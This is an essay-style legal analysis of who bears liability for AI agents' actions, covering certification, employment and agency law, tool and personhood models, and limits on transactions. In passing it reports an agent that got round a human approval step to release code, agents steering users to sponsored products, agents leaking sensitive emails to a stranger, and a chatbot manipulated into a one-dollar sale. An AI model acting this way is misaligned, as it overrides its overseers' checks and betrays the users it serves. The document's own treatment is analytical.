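Certification would make the agent's provider meet a standard before banks and other platforms had to admit its product. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse the idea with an economic model of three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform, which could be a bank. The parties invest first and bargain over the gains afterwards. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements:

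1. If the platform decides, it can keep out dangerous agents. But it can also wait until a provider has spent money adapting its agent, then block it or demand a large share of the gains. Providers and users who expect this invest too little.
2. If the user decides, the platform loses that power. But the provider doesn't bear all the costs of fraud or leaked data, so it spends too little on safety.
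3. Under certification, the platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may exclude one that fails the standard. Certified agents must show, among other things, that the user authorised them and can revoke their access, and that others can audit what they did.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, which use assumed values and don't estimate any real dispute, certification can waste less value than either alternative. The model also supports platform control where protecting identity, infrastructure or third parties matters most, and a bank account arguably fits that description. But the banks' $47 billion interest in the answer weakens their claim to decide alone. An independent certifier would be better placed to distinguish unsafe agents from merely inconvenient ones.

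Britain's rules on payment initiation are a working example of this approach. A bank can't refuse a licensed company just because it is a competitor, but may deny access for justified reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised payments. The rules improve on a purely technical certificate by also requiring insurance.

Insurance would matter for agents too, since even a certified agent will sometimes spend $2,000 instead of $200. If this happened to one customer in 10,000 each year, covering the $1,800 overspend would cost the provider 18 cents per customer annually. The provider can spread that cost over everyone who uses its agent, whereas an uninsured customer would bear the whole $1,800. The cover would need some limits, or customers would have less reason to set sensible budgets.

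A certificate can also go out of date, as an audit can, so the certifier would have to retest the agent after each material change.

Certification would do least for the woman who lost the job. It works by controlling access to something the agent needs, such as a bank account, but the plumbing company's agent needed only an email address. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An employer that followed this advice would have rejected an email from an unregistered agent, provided it could tell that an agent had sent it. If the agent had been registered, the woman would have known whom to sue, but she could still have recovered only what the company or its insurer could pay.

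## Would employment law or agency law fit AI agents better?

A contractor that the bank pays to handle refunds is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and face claims in court. It can promise to follow the refund policy, pay for its mistakes and take more care after a fine. An AI agent can do none of these things. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Its developer can train it to make fewer mistakes, but the threat of a fine influences only the companies that would have to pay.

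The outsourcing rule therefore applies to the companies behind the agent. The bank is responsible to its regulator for the vendor's work, whatever the agent's legal status. The rule doesn't settle civil liability, because a claimant usually has to show that some person committed a wrong. It also doesn't settle whether the bank must keep a promise the agent made. To decide those questions, the law could treat the agent as an employee, a legal agent (someone with authority to act for another), a tool or a legal person.

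### The AI agent as an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if it hired and trained her carefully. English law requires employment or a very similar relationship, and a close connection between the wrong and the work.

In *Various Claimants v Catholic Child Welfare Society* (2012), a case in the UK Supreme Court, Lord Phillips gave five reasons why this is usually fair:

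1. The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance.
2. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf.
3. The work was probably part of the employer's business.
4. The employer created the risk by giving the employee the work.
5. The employer had some control over the employee.

All five apply to a bank that uses a refunds agent, and the first applies more strongly because the agent has no money. They help explain why the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does, as they are for what an employee does.

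The reasons for vicarious liability fit AI agents better than the doctrine itself does. Vicarious liability holds one person liable for another's wrong, so somebody must first have committed a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, reached this conclusion in a legal statement on AI published on 7 July 2026. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it.

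Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the taskforce's reasoning that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system isn't a person and cannot itself be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. For example, if a bank employee approves an agent's payments without reading them, the bank may have to pay for the employee's wrong. But if the agent makes the same payments without anyone's approval, no employee has committed a wrong for which the bank could be vicariously liable.

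The Competition and Markets Authority's comparison still holds despite this, because consumer law places its duties directly on the business, so the regulator doesn't need to find that the agent did wrong. The comparison describes the result a business should expect, but a stranger who sues in negligence cannot rely on it.

The taskforce's final version partly fills the gap through non-delegable duties, which its draft had not considered. A hospital that owes such a duty to its patients is likely to be liable if an AI system harms them, even if the hospital was not negligent in using it. The same goes for an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. But in *Woodland* the school's liability depended on negligence by the contractor's staff, and software can't be negligent, so a court would presumably have to consider whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless.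 These duties also don't cover most of the bank's customers.

Legislation could go further. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the humans. Liability would then not depend on the agent committing a legal wrong. Courts would still need a standard for the agent's conduct, and the group proposed using the standard for human helpers until the technology outperforms them. This resembles the human standard that Reed and colleagues favour, and it raises the same difficulty of choosing which human to compare the agent with.

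Employment law also lets employers escape liability in some cases. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor at the supermarket chain put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business. An AI agent has no personal vendettas, but a firm might make a similar argument about an agent that exceeded its permissions and attacked another company. The argument would fail in the receipts case, where the agent was doing the bank's own work badly. The outsourcing rule has no comparable exception, so the employment model would sometimes give a bank's customers less protection.

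### The AI agent as a legal agent

Agency law governs people who deal with others on behalf of someone else, called the principal, as an estate agent does when selling a house. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the relationship begins when both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Which of the agent's commitments the principal must honour depends mainly on the agent's authority.

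Actual authority covers what the principal tells the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells her at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 or $75. She probably has implied authority to do so, because the job is urgent and her boss set no limit.

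Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable third party believes the agent has authority to perform. That belief has to come from the principal's own conduct, so an agent can't create the authority by claiming to have it. A bank that puts an agent on its website to settle refunds gives customers good reason to think the agent can agree to a refund. By contrast, when a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a car for a dollar in 2023, no reasonable buyer would have believed that the chatbot had that authority.

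These ideas suit AI agents remarkably well, since "settle valid refund requests" leaves much the same gaps as the boss's instructions. But Desai and Riedl don't want courts to treat software as a legal agent. They use agency law as a specification, a list of the harms that engineers should prevent and the goals they should meet:

- To set the agent's authority, they rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed commands through which one program can make requests of another. A payments tool that rejects anything above £250 limits an agent more firmly than a contract limits a person.
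- To fill gaps in the instructions, they rely on value alignment, the training that makes a model act consistently with human values.
- To deal with conflicts of interest, they want developers to add a legal agent's duty of loyalty to that training.
- To prevent or correct mistakes, they want agents to explain what they are doing in time for the user to intervene.

The duty of loyalty is the most valuable addition. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within the user's limit, and she may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

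Cheong and colleagues cite evidence of this danger. In a 2026 study of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Some of this behaviour was a response to hidden instructions of the kind a company building an agent would write. In other research, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent.

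Desai and Riedl's approach is good advice for building an agent, but it doesn't determine who pays when the agent makes a mistake. An API can reject a payment that is too large but still allow a small one to the wrong person. Training reduces mistakes but doesn't provide compensation for those that remain.

### Why agency law does not apply directly

A legal agent has to consent to act, and software can't. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under the common law. A legislature could drop the consent requirement, but it would then face a harder problem about money.

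Agency law relies on the agent being able to pay. Suppose the boss had set a limit of $100 and the assistant spent $150. Riedl and Desai explain that if this exceeded her authority, she would owe the extra $50. Software can't owe money, so the principal or the outsider has to bear the loss. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, which makes agency law least useful where an AI system is most autonomous.

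Suppose an employee of the plumbing company installs a purchasing agent without telling anyone, and the agent orders £30,000 of copper pipe. The company never gave the seller any reason to think the agent had authority. A human who falsely claimed authority would have to compensate the seller. With an AI agent, the seller would need another claim against the company or the employee.

It is also unclear who the principal is. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the company that trains the model, the company that runs it, the agent's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent and extensive influence, which the user can't easily see, over an agent that is supposed to act for the user. Lee argues that present agency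 law can't deal with them adequately, but she would adapt it rather than abandon it.

Law schools shape lawyers but don't compete with clients for control over them, because a school can't change a lawyer's judgment overnight after she has started work. A model provider can do this to an AI agent with an update, and a vendor can do it by rewriting the agent's instructions. Their degree of influence varies, however. A provider that trains a model to be cautious in general has much less to do with a refused refund than a vendor that instructs the agent to keep refunds low.

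Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a court could treat the company providing a shopping agent as the customer's legal agent. This avoids the problem of consent because a company can agree to act. It can also owe loyalty and pay damages. If the company exceeded its authority, the court might also consider whether the customer ratified the purchase by accepting it afterwards. Mobley's claim against Workday similarly relies on treating the provider as an agent.

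This works best for a vendor that manages a task for a known customer. It hardly works for a model provider that doesn't know the task exists. Vendors will also write terms denying that they act for anyone, though a court might disregard those terms if the vendor had advertised its product as acting in the customer's interest.

Agency law also bars a legal agent from passing on its authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely mechanical tasks. Blycha and colleagues conclude that this rule doesn't govern an AI agent that creates another, because the first AI agent is not a legal agent. They think the reason for the rule may apply more strongly to AI, since an AI agent can create other agents faster than any principal could review them.

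### The AI agent as a tool

If the agent is a tool, its acts are those of the person using it, so attribution is easy. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The Act also gives some relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, if the program offers no reasonable way to correct it. That helps a customer who types 100 when she meant 10, but not one whose own agent makes the same mistake.

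*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports on discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May 2026. The group started from a position close to the tool view. They agreed that AI agents aren't legal persons, and most thought that contract law and negligence could deal with many cases. When an agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it to the person who gave them.

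Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent departs from its instructions. One member of the group described an agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the repair. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. The company was clearly using the agent, but it is much less clear that anyone was careless, since someone had installed an approval step.

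Some claims also depend on what a person knew or intended. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the majority focused on the programmer's knowledge, which is workable for a program that follows fixed rules. With an AI agent, the programmer may never have contemplated the choice the agent made, and the company could use this to deny knowing about it. The dissenting judge preferred to ask whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have recognised a serious error. That test suits AI agents better because it does not depend on anyone's actual state of mind, although IMDA's group worried that it would make contracts less certain.

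Proving who caused a loss may be harder still. Some of the group thought courts could handle this as they do other complicated evidence. Others thought it might be nearly impossible for a claimant to establish what went wrong inside a trained model. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why English courts could not apply the rule on "material contribution", which they already use for industrial diseases. Under that rule, if several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, a claimant may succeed against a party that contributed materially, even if its breach was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself to cause the harm.

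The rule covers fewer cases than it seems to. A customer wouldn't need it in the example of instructions hidden in an attachment, because correcting any one of the three weaknesses would have prevented the payment. It could help her if several careless companies had each made wrongful refusals somewhat more common. She would still have to prove that each company she sued owed her a duty and breached it, and she usually wouldn't have enough evidence to do so. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce also concludes that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

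Under the taskforce's approach to defamation, a person publishes a statement by participating in its publication or authorising it. A person is more likely to have done so if they reviewed the AI's output beforehand, or deliberately deployed the AI to make statements to the public in the course of business. In the case of the woman who lost a job offer because of the plumbing company's agent, the company didn't review the email, and an email to one employer is hardly a statement to the public. But the company did set up its agent to write to people about debts, so she has a reasonable argument that it authorised the message. A drawback of the first factor is that it makes a company that checks its agent's messages easier to sue than one that doesn't.

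The statement isn't law, though English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce also warns in the statement that professionals could be liable for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have used it, a point Mandagere (2026) emphasises in the title of *You could be liable for not using AI*. If such liability becomes common, it will weaken one of the main arguments for holding deploying firms strictly responsible, which is that they could have done without the agent.

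Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. Some members of IMDA's group saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Others were reluctant to call an AI agent a dangerous thing. The group also described a system in which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The outsourcing rule already works similarly when a bank owes its customers redress, except that the liability caps prevent the bank from recovering most of what it paid.

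### The AI agent as a legal person

In 2011 Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded that the law would eventually need to accept some form of personhood for artificial agents. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

The best case for making an AI agent a legal person starts from companies. They aren't human, but the law lets them own property and be sued because this is useful. An AI agent with its own insurance would give an injured person one defendant. She wouldn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the agent's instructions or the payments tool, and the insurer could pursue the companies involved afterwards. The cost might be tolerable. If the refunds agent causes one £8 million loss every hundred years on average and handles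 120,000 requests a year, full cover would cost about 67p a request before the insurer's expenses and profit.

But all the benefit in that example comes from the insurance. The bank could buy the same policy in its own name, and the law could require it to, without making the agent a legal person. The Commission's expert group also concluded that personhood was unnecessary for liability.

Giving AI agents legal personhood without compulsory insurance would be worse than the present law. If customers could claim only against an agent that owned £10,000, the bank would have a strong incentive to keep the agent's assets low. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood could give software a liability shield and erode accountability. Air Canada made a similar argument when, in the tribunal's words, it suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity".

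Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She points out that legal systems have recognised non-human persons for two millennia, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, punish and replace. An AI agent reverses this arrangement, because it can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

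She then sorts agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against each group. All five fail for the third group because there is no one to hold responsible. Legal personhood would allow a claim to name the agent as defendant, but it would not provide a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent.

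This argument is persuasive against bare personhood, the version she attacks. A law that required every artificial person to have a human representative and insurance would avoid much of her criticism. It would also closely resemble her own alternative, which borrows from rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. She proposes six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension.

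Her layers would work well for agents whose operators want access to banks and shops. They are weaker against operators who want to stay hidden, because an agent can send emails from anywhere, whereas a ship eventually has to enter a port. This issue barely arises for the bank's refunds agent, because the bank, the vendor and the model provider can all be identified and located.

### Limits on what an agent may agree to

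A legislature can limit an AI agent's powers without settling what it is. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, make three proposals for EU contract law:

1. A contract should not fail merely because no human reviewed what the agent did. It should bind the organisation that deployed the agent, except where the other side acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority.
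2. A statute should list transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. Examples are selling core assets, restructuring a company, and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million, depending on the sector.
3. Firms should choose a standard grade of authority for each agent and display it, with a "traffic light" colour for people and a digital certificate for other software. Private limits would not affect outsiders unless they knew or should have known of them.

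(The listed acts are ones that a firm may not hand to an AI agent at all, unlike work covered by a non-delegable duty.)

German law already limits human agents this way. Hacker and Holweg note that a general commercial agent has no authority to sell the principal's whole business or its land, even if the other side believes otherwise. A clear list of excluded transactions protects a company if a fraudster tricks its agent into signing a ruinous contract, and it is reasonable to expect the buyer of a factory to look for a human signature.

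The list would do little about the losses that a refunds agent causes. If the agent can pay at most £250 at a time, an £8 million loss consists of at least 32,000 payments, each far below the threshold. A limit would have to apply to the combined value of payments, as the bank's own daily limit does. The list also protects the firm that deploys the agent more than the people the agent deals with. A bank's customers would be better protected by a list of decisions that an agent may not make about them, such as closing an account or issuing the final rejection of a complaint.

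The GDPR has a rule of roughly this kind. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, but in most of them the person can insist on human intervention. Closing someone's account would probably count as significant, but refusing a £40 refund probably would not. The UK relaxed its version in 2025, moving away from fixed prohibitions.

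The traffic light is the best of the three proposals for transactions between machines. If the agent that bought the $2,000 laptop had carried a certificate stating the customer's $200 limit, the shop's software could have read the limit, and the sale would not have bound the customer.

Using colours to show an agent's level of authority is riskier when a business displays them to consumers. Hacker and Holweg suggest that Air Canada's chatbot could have announced that it had authority to give information and sell tickets but not to grant special discounts, so any promise of a discount would have been void. Moffatt, the customer, claimed for careless misinformation, not breach of a promise, so he might still have won. But the warning would have made it harder for him to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot. A firm chooses its own agent's level of authority, so it could let the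 agent take customers' money but not issue refunds. Consumer law would have to prevent that, because the arrangement would be unfair even if it were clearly labelled.

The table compares the four classifications with the outsourcing rule.

| Approach | Deploying firm | Model provider | Injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing rule | Answers to its regulator for the work, if it is a regulated firm | Usually answers only through contracts | May get redress from the firm, but the rule itself gives her no general right to damages |
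| Employee | Would pay without being at fault, if legislation removed the need for a wrong by the agent | Owes nothing as an employer | Would have to show that a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong |
| Legal agent | Must honour acts within actual or apparent authority, and may escape the rest | Uncertain, because agency law has no settled place for a "shadow principal" | Does well if she reasonably relied on the agent's authority, and less well if she is a stranger |
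| Tool | Must honour the agent's transactions, but usually pays damages only for its own fault | Pays only for its own fault or for a defective product | Knows who used the agent, but usually has to prove fault |
| Legal person | May escape liability unless the law preserves claims against it | May escape in the same way | Has a single defendant, but collects only what the agent's assets or insurance can pay |
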